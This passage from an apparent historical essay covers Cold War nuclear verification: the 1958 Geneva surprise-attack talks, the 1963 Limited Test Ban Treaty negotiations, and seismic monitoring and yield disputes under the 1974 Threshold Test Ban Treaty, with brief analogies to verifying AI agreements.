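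The two sides probably would not have found a common subject even if Washington had given its delegates more freedom. The American experts were most interested in limiting missiles, but the Soviet delegates said long-range missiles were not open to discussion at Geneva. The Soviet proposals about Germany and foreign bases would have meant reopening the whole military position of the West in Europe.

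On the last day, Kuznetsov told reporters that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958) quotes him as saying that the West had turned the conference into "a means of preparing a surprise attack". That accusation was propaganda, but the complaint about intelligence had some basis. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had listed better information about the Soviet Union among the benefits of an agreement, and seen strong signs that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from equal access.

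Kistiakowsky, a leading scientist in the American delegation, had the same worry about inspection of the United States. Inspectors would learn where American striking forces were, how ready they were and how well they were protected. If the system then failed to give warning, it would have helped the attacker. He privately doubted the system's value, but the delegation presented papers asserting it.

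The two sides did very little technical work together. The American missile specialists never had a working session with their Soviet counterparts, and wrote afterwards that if they had, they would probably have needed a good calculator, graph paper and logarithm tables. They did not meet their allies' missile experts as a group until 25 November. Even then, they couldn't speak freely about American missiles, so they took many of the details from the magazine *Aviation Week*. In the summer, by contrast, the Soviet side had changed its estimates after seeing Western data.

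The Eastern delegations offered to work through Christmas or resume on 5 January, but the Western delegations refused to fix a date. All ten delegations agreed to report to their governments, and officials said diplomats would look for terms of reference that would make another meeting worthwhile.

### How much the comparison can bear

Experts can study how to detect an explosion without anyone deciding whether to ban testing. Scoville recalls that the Soviet delegates tried to widen the summer conference too, to include an agreement to stop testing. The Western delegations refused, and the technical work went ahead because the physics did not depend on such an agreement.

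Surprise attack is harder to separate from policy. An inspector has to know which forces to watch and how much readiness is suspicious, and both depend on what the governments have agreed to allow. A country allowed no missiles needs a different inspection system from one allowed two hundred. Experts asked to verify an agreement on "dangerous AI" would have the same difficulty until someone told them which systems or acts it covered.

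The quarrel in Washington supports this explanation. American officials could not agree among themselves on what the experts should discuss, even before any Soviet delegate had objected. They had no such dispute over the subject of the summer conference, although they had left much else unsettled.

However, the Soviet government may have wanted an agreement in August and not in November. The American officials who met before the conference generally believed that the test-detection report depended on a political decision in Moscow to reach agreement. One of them, Philip Farley, suggested that the Soviet leaders had hoped to put pressure on the United States and were surprised when it offered to negotiate. If he was right, a well-defined subject made the experts' work possible in the summer but was not why they agreed.

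The political timing was certainly worse. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960, Berlin Crisis, 1958–1959, Volume VIII*, dates the start of the crisis to Khrushchev's speech of 10 November, the day the conference opened. The Soviet Union was threatening to hand its functions in Berlin to East Germany, and it sent the Western powers a formal note about this on 27 November.

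The test-ban negotiators, who were also in Geneva, were having trouble too. The N.Z. Press Association's *Two Geneva Meetings* reported fears of a "double deadlock", since the three nuclear powers had been arguing about their agenda for a week. Their subject was very well defined, but that was evidently not enough to prevent such a dispute. They got past it, and by January they were arguing about seismic data.

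Surprise attack was also a more sensitive subject than test detection. A test-detection post would mainly have recorded signals from the earth and air, while inspectors guarding against surprise attack would have looked at the bombers and missiles themselves. Two governments with a clear agenda might still have refused such inspections.

The two conferences were also not independent, so one cannot serve as a proper control for the other. Scientists' success at one meeting can make their governments more cautious about the next. The first conference helped to narrow the American position at the second, because the Joint Chiefs had seen technical talks turn into a political commitment and did not want that to happen again.

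Comparing only two conferences that differed in so many ways cannot isolate the effect of the missing subject. Its absence would explain why the experts did so little joint work, but they may have lacked a subject because their governments did not want to be committed to one. The case suggests, but does not prove, that expert talks need a defined subject, and it gives no reason to think that defining one would have saved this conference.

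### The idea of stability

The preparations had more influence than the conference. Kistiakowsky's group had defined "stability" as freedom from the threat of surprise attack, and said it depended heavily on whether a country's retaliatory forces could survive. *Stability* (1958), an American paper of 29 October, developed criteria for judging how stable the two sides' forces were. Two days after the conference opened, another paper titled *Stability* (McRae, Lowry and Harrison, 1958) applied the idea to the forces expected in 1962.

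Wohlstetter, who advised the American delegation, had meanwhile written a draft of *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. It circulated among the officials and experts preparing in Washington, including the economist Thomas Schelling. Wohlstetter argued that two countries with vulnerable nuclear forces are like gunfighters in a Western. Each gunfighter can win by shooting first and will probably die if he waits, so even a country that does not want a war has a reason to start one. That reason disappears if both countries can retaliate after an attack. Each side is therefore safer when the other's weapons are also hard to destroy.

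In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling credited the attention to surprise attack with much of a widespread change, over the previous year or so, in thinking about what arms control could be for. Rivals could agree on measures that left both with secure nuclear forces, even if this meant different weapons or more of them. Schelling expected such measures to be hard to negotiate, because experts would disagree about which weapons were stabilising and their answers would soon be out of date. For example, a satellite that both sides welcomed for the warning it gave might turn out a year later to be useful for aiming missiles.

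*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* says that the idea of stability arguably underlies the 1972 American-Soviet agreements on missile defences and strategic arms, but it is mostly critical of the idea. It points out that strategists never settled on a definition of stability, and that Schelling also recommended ways to use the risk of nuclear war to coerce an opponent, which is unlikely to promote stability.

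Colby and Gerson call the run-up to the conference a watershed because it made influential American experts think about both sides' fears at once. They also show that Wohlstetter and fellow strategist Bernard Brodie had each made the basic point in 1954, so the conference probably just spread the idea sooner. Almost all of this influence came from the work done in Washington. American strategists assumed that Soviet leaders would react to vulnerable forces as they themselves would. They had little evidence for this, and the Geneva sessions provided little more.

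## The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty: banning what each side could detect alone

After the surprise-attack experts went home, the test-ban negotiators stayed in Geneva and spent three years trying to write a treaty that would ban every kind of nuclear test and let inspectors visit the sites of suspicious events. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 does not provide for inspections or ban underground tests. It took ten days to negotiate. The West had offered Moscow nearly the same terms in 1961 and 1962, and Moscow had refused.

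### The moratorium

The moratorium that began in November 1958 lasted almost three years. Both sides prepared for it by testing as fast as they could. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reports that Eisenhower enlarged the American series of summer 1958 with a possible pause in mind. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests that September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the American moratorium had begun. Eisenhower chose to overlook the last two.

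The negotiators came closest to a comprehensive treaty in the summer of 1960. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, lists what the three powers had agreed by August. They would ban all tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, and all underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude above 4.75. A moratorium would cover smaller underground tests while scientists looked for better ways to detect them. The West wanted it to last 27 months, and Moscow wanted four or five years. They also disagreed about who would sit on the control commission and whether to allow three or twenty inspections a year.

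Much of this was undone in 1961. In March the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent to a single administrator for the control system and asked for a council of three, each with a veto. At a summit in Vienna in June, Khrushchev told Kennedy that a test ban would have to be part of general disarmament. Kennedy came home looking for a way to leave the talks and put the blame on Moscow. On 1 September the Soviet Union resumed testing.

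McDonnell attributes the collapse mainly to American fears. The Hardtack II data made cheating look easier to hide, so officials worried more about falling behind and less about a long-term agreement. This explains American behavior better than Soviet behavior. Washington had the data by January 1959, but the moratorium lasted another two and a half years. In April 1961, American intelligence agencies still thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union had tested in secret. The moratorium ended because Moscow, which had always played down the problem of detection, decided to test openly.

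### Why Moscow refused a partial ban

One way around the inspection problem was to leave underground tests out of the ban. Clemens and Griffiths count four Western offers to do this, in April 1959, February 1960, September 1961 and August 1962. The terms changed, though they treat the offers as the same alternative. The April 1959 offer included international controls on atmospheric tests and was meant as the first stage of a wider ban. By September 1961 the United States and Britain were willing to rely on each country's own instruments.

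Khrushchev called the 1959 offer "deceptive to the world", and in 1961 Moscow objected that underground tests could continue. The objection made sense, because between 1951 and 1958 the United States carried out 22 underground tests and the Soviet Union none. In April 1961 Khrushchev told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that the Soviet Union had never tested underground because, if war came, it would use its biggest weapons. A partial ban would therefore have stopped every kind of test the Soviet Union had carried out, while letting the United States continue testing underground, which it already knew how to do.

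The 1961 offer also came two days after the Soviet Union began a new series of nuclear tests, which would include a 50-megaton explosion. American motives were mixed. McDonnell quotes a State Department memorandum from June 1961 that recommended proposing an atmospheric ban because Moscow would then have to reject a reasonable offer.

In counter-offers in November 1961 and August 1962, Moscow said it would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water if a moratorium covered underground tests. The West had accepted the idea of such a moratorium in 1960, but after September 1961 it would not rely on another promise that Moscow could break at will. According to Clemens and Griffiths, such mistiming was common in the talks. For example, Moscow proposed a two- or three-year moratorium in 1957, but the West was prepared to accept one only in 1960 and early 1961.

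### Three inspections or seven

A comprehensive ban still depended on telling underground explosions from earthquakes. American and British specialists met in March 1962 to assess how well their countries could do this from outside the Soviet Union, and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) gives their conclusions. Western stations could detect events in the Soviet Union down to a magnitude of about 4.75, or about 125 shallow events a year. They could locate each one to within a radius of 10 to 20 kilometres, so inspectors would have had to search about 300 to 1,250 square kilometres for each event.

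But the stations could identify an event as an earthquake only at large magnitudes. The network that the Conference of Experts had designed would detect events down to magnitude 3.75, though it could not be ready much before 1965. It would also record about 1,000 shallow Soviet events a year, so there would be many more to explain.

Suppose inspectors chose at random among 125 events, one of which was a secret test. Three inspections would give them a 2.4% chance of finding the test (3 ÷ 125), seven would give them 5.6%, and twenty would give them 16%. Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious events first and a country that cheated might need several tests. Even so, the choice between three and seven inspections remained a political judgement, as Daley describes.

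The Western governments nevertheless maintained that science had to determine the number of inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's official history of the talks, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The number they asked for fell by about two-thirds in three years. The drop had some scientific basis, since Kennedy announced in August 1962 that data from Project Vela would allow fewer inspections, but his letters to Khrushchev show that some of it was bargaining.

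The letters followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of testing. He offered two or three inspections a year, apparently believing he was accepting an American number, because he had understood that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was between eight and ten. Kennedy regarded eight to ten as a large concession and had hoped Khrushchev would match it. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering it only for the sake of an agreement.

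| Date | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| 1961 to autumn 1962 | 12–20 | 3, later withdrawn |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | no more than 3 |
| July 1963 | no inspections for a partial ban | none for any ban |

A compromise of five inspections might not have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about the size of the area inspectors could search, the nationality of the teams and the kind of event that would justify a visit. Khrushchev wanted inspections only in earthquake regions. Kennedy objected that an unexplained event in a region without earthquakes would be the most suspicious. In March 1962, neutral countries had tried to avoid the dispute by suggesting that an international scientific body inspect at the invitation of the country concerned. Washington thought this meant the country would more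 or less have to issue the invitation, while Moscow thought the country could decline.

### The Moscow talks

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the three powers would meet in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly called for a ban that left out underground tests.

The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July. Harriman reports in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev began by withdrawing his offer of inspections and said he would not agree to a single one. He would still have signed a comprehensive ban without inspections. When Harriman assured him that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room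 with the cat, but Khrushchev said it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

At the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to let Western inspectors watch Soviet railway junctions, ports and airfields for signs of a surprise attack, much as his delegates had done in 1958. Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, and Khrushchev said no. He was evidently willing to accept foreign inspectors when he could choose what they saw, but inspectors looking for a nuclear test would have had to go wherever a tremor had occurred.

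Each Western delegation had brought two scientists, and Harriman suggested that they meet Soviet scientists to discuss how to identify underground tests. Khrushchev said they would have nothing concrete to discuss, because the talks now concerned only a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Khrushchev wanted a nonaggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Harriman had agreed with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to aim for a test ban that was not tied to other issues (Harriman, 1963, *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*). After the first meeting, Harriman was fairly sure that Khrushchev would sign without the pact.

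The two sides then compared drafts. The Western draft was the one the United States and Britain had presented in August 1962. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman records that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, accepted much of it but objected to two provisions. One allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes if all three powers agreed, and the other let a party withdraw. Gromyko thought both would make the treaty look weaker to the public. The Americans cared more about withdrawal, because China was working on a bomb and the Senate would want to know what the United States could do if China tested one. They gave up the exemption for peaceful explosions and kept the withdrawal clause.

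Officials in Washington also worried about the Senate. They met on 21 July to discuss how Congress would react, and the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) records that one of them urged that the text not mention underground tests at all. The treaty does mention them, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

### What the treaty prohibits

The operative text is very short.

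- **Article I, paragraph 1(a)** bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control.
- **Article I, paragraph 1(b)** extends the ban to any other environment, which in practice means underground, if the explosion causes radioactive debris to be present outside the country's borders.
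- **Article I, paragraph 2** forbids a party to cause, encourage or take part in such explosions anywhere.
- **Article II** lets parties amend the treaty by majority vote, but the majority must include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Each of the three therefore has a veto.
- **Article III** opens the treaty to all states.
- **Article IV** lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

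The treaty has no article on verification. It provides for no inspectors, control posts or commission, does not require the parties to share data, and contains no procedure for dealing with a suspected violation. Each government has to watch the others with its own national technical means and decide for itself how to respond to what it finds.

In 1956 Soviet premier Bulganin told Eisenhower that a ban would need no international control, because no country could explode a nuclear weapon without others recording it. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. By 1963 the West had accepted Bulganin's argument for tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but still rejected it for tests underground. The Conference of Experts had recommended no system for detecting tests in space. Scientists from the three powers met again in 1959 and described three possible arrangements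 of satellites for this purpose. Moscow formally accepted their report, but the treaty does not provide for joint satellites.

An atmospheric test of less than a kiloton might still have escaped notice. The two governments could accept that risk partly because they could legally test small weapons underground, so they had little to gain from testing them secretly in the air.

### Debris and peaceful explosions

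An underground explosion can vent, releasing radioactive gas and particles to the surface through cracks. Harriman reports that Gromyko understood paragraph 1(b) as a ban on underground tests that vented and spread radioactivity, and had no objection. The paragraph sets no minimum amount of debris. Read literally, it bans any test that sends even a trace across a border, so a neighbour with better instruments will find more violations.

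Such cases soon arose. Hansard (1966) records the British prime minister telling Parliament that a Soviet test in January 1965 had released a small amount of debris, and that a properly conducted test would release none. An American test called Baneberry, in December 1970, was far worse, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a collection of declassified documents. The explosion, hundreds of feet underground, opened a crack 315 feet long and sent up a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high.

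The National Security Archive reports that State Department officials regarded some Soviet venting as "technical violations", but that a gentlemen's agreement kept both superpowers from criticising each other over it in public. They complained in private instead. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State* describes an official calling in a Soviet diplomat to hand him a note about venting and the need to comply fully with the treaty. The venting was detectable, but both governments had broken the same rule, apparently by accident, and neither wanted to lose the treaty over it.

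The treaty's ban on taking part in other countries' tests was also unclear in borderline cases. France did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. The Pentagon ran secret programmes to monitor the French tests, and the State Department worried that these might violate the treaty.

Peaceful explosions were a bigger problem for the Americans, who had set up the Plowshare programme in 1957 to study the use of nuclear explosives in engineering. The first Soviet draft banned only weapons tests, and Hailsham pointed out that it would have left peaceful explosions legal everywhere. The final wording also covers "any other nuclear explosion", which removed the need to tell peaceful explosions from weapons tests. Kennedy's acting secretary of state, George Ball, explained that this was hard to do without additional controls, as the U.S. State Department recounts.

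Gromyko replied that the Americans could still carry out peaceful explosions underground. Hailsham thought this missed the point, because a large engineering project would release debris into the air. An explosion that digs a canal or a harbour has to break the surface, and whether it is legal then depends on how far the wind carries the debris.

### Why both sides could accept it

Fallout had made testing a public issue. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, with a yield of about fifteen megatons instead of the expected eight. Fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and sickened its crew and the inhabitants of an atoll. Rain carrying debris from a Soviet test later fell on Japan. Researchers then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth. American public support for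 a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957.

This alarm helps explain the treaty's scope. The negotiators knew that a partial ban would end most fallout but not weapons development. Harriman told Khrushchev that it would relieve the world's fears for future generations. Khrushchev said it would reassure the public that contamination of the atmosphere would stop, but would not stop the arms race.

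He also said that there had already been enough tests, and that governments had an adequate basis for building more nuclear weapons. The five largest Soviet tests, all in 1961 and 1962, had a combined yield of about 127 megatons. Both countries had large arsenals by 1963, and they gave up much less by banning further explosions of this kind than they would have in 1958.

Each side could also go on testing underground. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* gives this as a reason both sides accepted the treaty. Kennedy recognised that the United States could develop weapons by underground testing alone, and that he could not get a comprehensive ban ratified. By then the Soviet Union had tried underground testing and believed its programme could continue that way. If so, Moscow's main objection to the 1961 offer had largely disappeared.

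### Testing after 1963

EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that underground testing increased after the treaty. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), by a participant in the later talks on limiting underground tests, describes this testing as intensive. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty even helped the two superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

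The total yield fell sharply, however. All Soviet tests after 1963 together yielded about 38 megatons, less than a third of the yield of those five explosions in 1961 and 1962. American tests over the same period had about the same total yield. The concentration of radioactive particles in the atmosphere also fell substantially, although France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty succeeded as a public health measure but achieved much less toward the larger aim stated in its preamble, restraining the arms race.

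### How much the scientists contributed

Moscow rejected the Western draft in August 1962 and accepted much of it eleven months later. That timing is the best clue to what caused the treaty. Scientists had agreed in 1958 on how to detect atmospheric tests, and the public had been worried about fallout since 1954, so neither the agreement nor the worry can explain why Khrushchev changed his mind when he did.

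The missile crisis is the usual explanation for the treaty, and Khrushchev's letter of December 1962 supports it. But months of deadlock over inspections followed the crisis. Clemens and Griffiths also cite a Chinese claim that Moscow told Beijing on 25 August 1962 that it was ready to sign an agreement with the United States against the spread of nuclear weapons. If this is true, Soviet policy had begun to shift before the crisis. However, China had a motive to make the claim, because by then it was denouncing Moscow for working with the Americans.

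Harriman thought the quarrel with China was the main reason. Three days into the talks, he cabled a theory that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign in order to isolate China, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations. He said he was only beginning to piece this together. Kennedy's speech of 10 June probably helped too. Khrushchev told Harriman it was the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, though he said so the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty.

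Supporters of Pugwash can cite a more specific example of its influence. At its conference in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists signed a statement about "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that would record earthquakes and explosions without foreign staff. Within four months, Khrushchev and Kennedy were discussing the idea in their letters. Khrushchev proposed three sites in the Soviet Union. Kennedy replied that the sites were outside the main earthquake zones, so stations there would help to detect events but not to identify them as earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them.

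Kennedy was less impressed. He told Khrushchev that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. He had an obvious reason to play down the statement, because Khrushchev was citing it as a proposal that the United States had accepted. Lloyd Berkner's panel had already recommended unmanned stations to the American government in March 1959, and Clemens and Griffiths call that proposal an antecedent of the black boxes. Pugwash seems to have contributed a version that Soviet scientists would sign. That version may also have made agreement on inspections harder, since Moscow later argued that automatic stations made inspections unnecessary. The treaty does not include black boxes because it bans tests that each side could detect alone.

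Pugwash may have had effects that left less evidence, such as getting Soviet scientists to take Western arguments home. These effects are hard to establish even for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the case Pugwash's supporters usually choose. Rani examined that case and found weak evidence that Soviet participants had changed their government's position, but thought it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway.

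The evidence that the official experts of 1958 influenced the 1963 treaty is stronger. Even the Atomic Energy Commission accepted their proposals for monitoring atmospheric tests, and within eight months of their report the West had offered to ban those tests first. In Moscow, Khrushchev could say there were no differences over the three environments. The governments built none of the 170 or so control posts the experts had designed, but relied on their judgement about which tests were easy to detect.

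They might have reached that judgement without an East-West conference, because a side that relies on its own instruments has to convince only itself that they work. In March 1962, American and British specialists assessed what the West could detect, with no Soviet scientists present. A joint finding matters more when a treaty requires joint equipment or visits. It was needed most for underground tests, but the two sides' scientists never reached lasting agreement about them.

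The experts' talks probably made a partial ban easier to propose and to defend in the Senate. They did not bring about its acceptance by the governments, who agreed to it only almost five years after the technical agreement on atmospheric tests. But if the scientists had still been arguing about the atmosphere in July 1963, Harriman and Hailsham could hardly have finished in ten days.

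## The threshold and comprehensive test bans: decades of building detection

In 1958, the means of detecting underground nuclear tests hardly existed, much as AI has nothing like a seismometer today. Scientists largely built them within about ten years, but the nuclear powers did not sign a treaty against all such tests until 1996, and it is still not in force.

### Project Vela

Lloyd Berkner's panel, which had looked for ways to repair the 1958 network, also told the American government to spend far more on seismology. In September 1959 the Defense Department began the research programme that became Project Vela. Its seismologists were to detect smaller explosions, find better ways of telling them from earthquakes, and develop techniques for on-site inspection. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the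 spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. Before Vela, pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996).

In 1958 most seismic records were on paper, and outsiders rarely saw them. Vela paid for a network of about 125 seismic stations with identical equipment, most of them outside the United States. Its researchers found that seismometers in deep boreholes were five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface. Vela also developed satellite sensors to detect explosions in space and the upper atmosphere, as DARPA's *Vela* describes.

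Better data also showed that the problem was smaller than officials had thought. Extrapolating from records made in 1932 and 1936, American officials had estimated that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4. By July 1962 the estimates had fallen to 40 and 170. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number was about zero.

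Most of that change came from a new way to identify earthquakes. The 1958 experts had relied on the direction of first motion, which turned out to be very unreliable because background noise often hides it. The new method compares the strength of body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with that of surface waves, which spread out along the ground. If an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong body waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong as the explosion's.

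The difference can be much larger. Longshot, an American test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965, had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body waves would have measured about 6.1. A later study of events above magnitude 4.5 found that 90% must be earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests. Comparing body and surface waves was enough to identify the rest.

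Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, although nobody had built the 170 control posts. The research that made this possible began to appear in 1963, too late for the treaty talks. Seismologists made most of their progress by studying real explosions, so much of the data they needed came from tests that a ban would have prevented. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the talks of the early 1960s.

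Some early data were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in a New Mexico salt formation. It sent out stronger seismic waves than the five-kiloton Logan test had in Nevada. The seismic data also placed it about 130 kilometres underground, where analysts would have classed it as an earthquake, when its real depth was about 350 metres. Gnome was the first clear sign to the Americans that explosions of the same yield could produce quite different magnitudes in different places, which became the main problem with the next treaty.

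### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It prohibits underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 sets the same limit for individual peaceful explosions, so that neither side can present a large weapon test as an engineering project.

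Seismology had little to do with the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing below 150, and he raised the American offer. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, a delegate recalls that the negotiators had left the limit to the leaders, and that he expected a figure between 100 and 300.

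Stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored a limit set at any of the three American figures. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was chosen mainly because it interfered least with American weapons development. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing very large weapons. Very large underground tests in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site where Americans believed it had tested weapons of up to three megatons. The two governments delayed the start of the limit until 31 March 1976, and the United States used the interval to test new warheads at several times the threshold.

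A threshold ban, unlike a complete ban, can be broken by accident, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly and a test planned close to the limit will sometimes exceed it. The two governments therefore agreed, in what became known as the "whoops" clause, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

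### Inferring yield from magnitude

To check a threshold, a government has to measure an explosion as well as detect it. Seismologists average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the result into a yield with this formula:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, multiplying the yield by ten adds only b to the magnitude, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield.

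The constants depend on the rock. For explosions in wet volcanic rock at the Nevada test site, a study published in 1981 gave a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. For Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, a 1992 study gave a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. (The American government keeps the values it used secret, so calculations with the published ones are only illustrative.)

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a 100-kiloton device at Balapan, well within the limit. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.95. An analyst who uses the Nevada constants calculates log Y = (5.95 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.51, which gives a yield of about 320 kilotons, more than twice the limit. With the Nevada constants, any Balapan test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

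The cause is the rock deep under Nevada, which is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of body waves. The rock under the Kazakh site is old and cold, and transmits the waves well. American seismologists knew about this problem before they had a threshold to check. The Longshot test had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the formula for Nevada gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

### The charge of Soviet cheating

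The remedy is to subtract a correction, about 0.4 with the published constants, from the Soviet magnitude before converting it to a yield. When the threshold took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that it should apply a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

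The table shows the effect of this choice on three lawful tests, using the published constants and taking half the correction as 0.2.

| True yield at Balapan | Magnitude | Apparent yield, Nevada constants | Apparent yield, half the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | 170 kilotons | 95 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 320 kilotons | 180 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 470 kilotons | 260 kilotons |

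The reviewers had reduced the risk of missing a violation by accepting more false alarms. That is a poor basis for accusing another government of breaking a treaty, though it may be sensible for a military warning system. American administrations made such accusations repeatedly between 1981 and 1990, usually alleging a "likely violation". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) went further and treated the violations as fact. Some of those who alleged cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*.

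The evidence was against the accusations. The Columbia University seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes corrected the body-wave estimates using surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were nearly identical in size and all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit and observing it. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts measured them in the same way.

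Officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and an equal chance of looking like 600 or more. A country planning to cheat could not know whether a test would be overestimated or underestimated, and each further test would make exposure more likely.

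Seismologists could also have reduced the error by averaging three independent methods. If each is accurate to within a factor of two, the average is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. In Nevada, where seismologists knew the geology and past yields, their estimates were accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

The treaty contained a way to settle the matter. Its protocol required both countries to announce their test sites, describe the geology and give the yields of two past or future tests for each distinct area, so that the other side could work out the right constants. But the treaty did not require this exchange until after ratification, and senators would not ratify a treaty they thought they could not verify. The exchange took place in June 1988, fourteen years after the signing. Even an exchange in 1974 would not have satisfied everyone, because the treaty gave neither side an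 independent way to check the yields the other reported.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted American instruments at the Soviet test site. His administration favoured a system called CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons.

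In 1987 specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help diplomats with the dispute over verification. They decided to compare their methods on real explosions, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts. Each country would set off one nuclear device at its own test site, and scientists from both would measure the yield. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to the White House statement issued that day, the purpose was to help the two governments agree on effective verification of the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The second was planned for September near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

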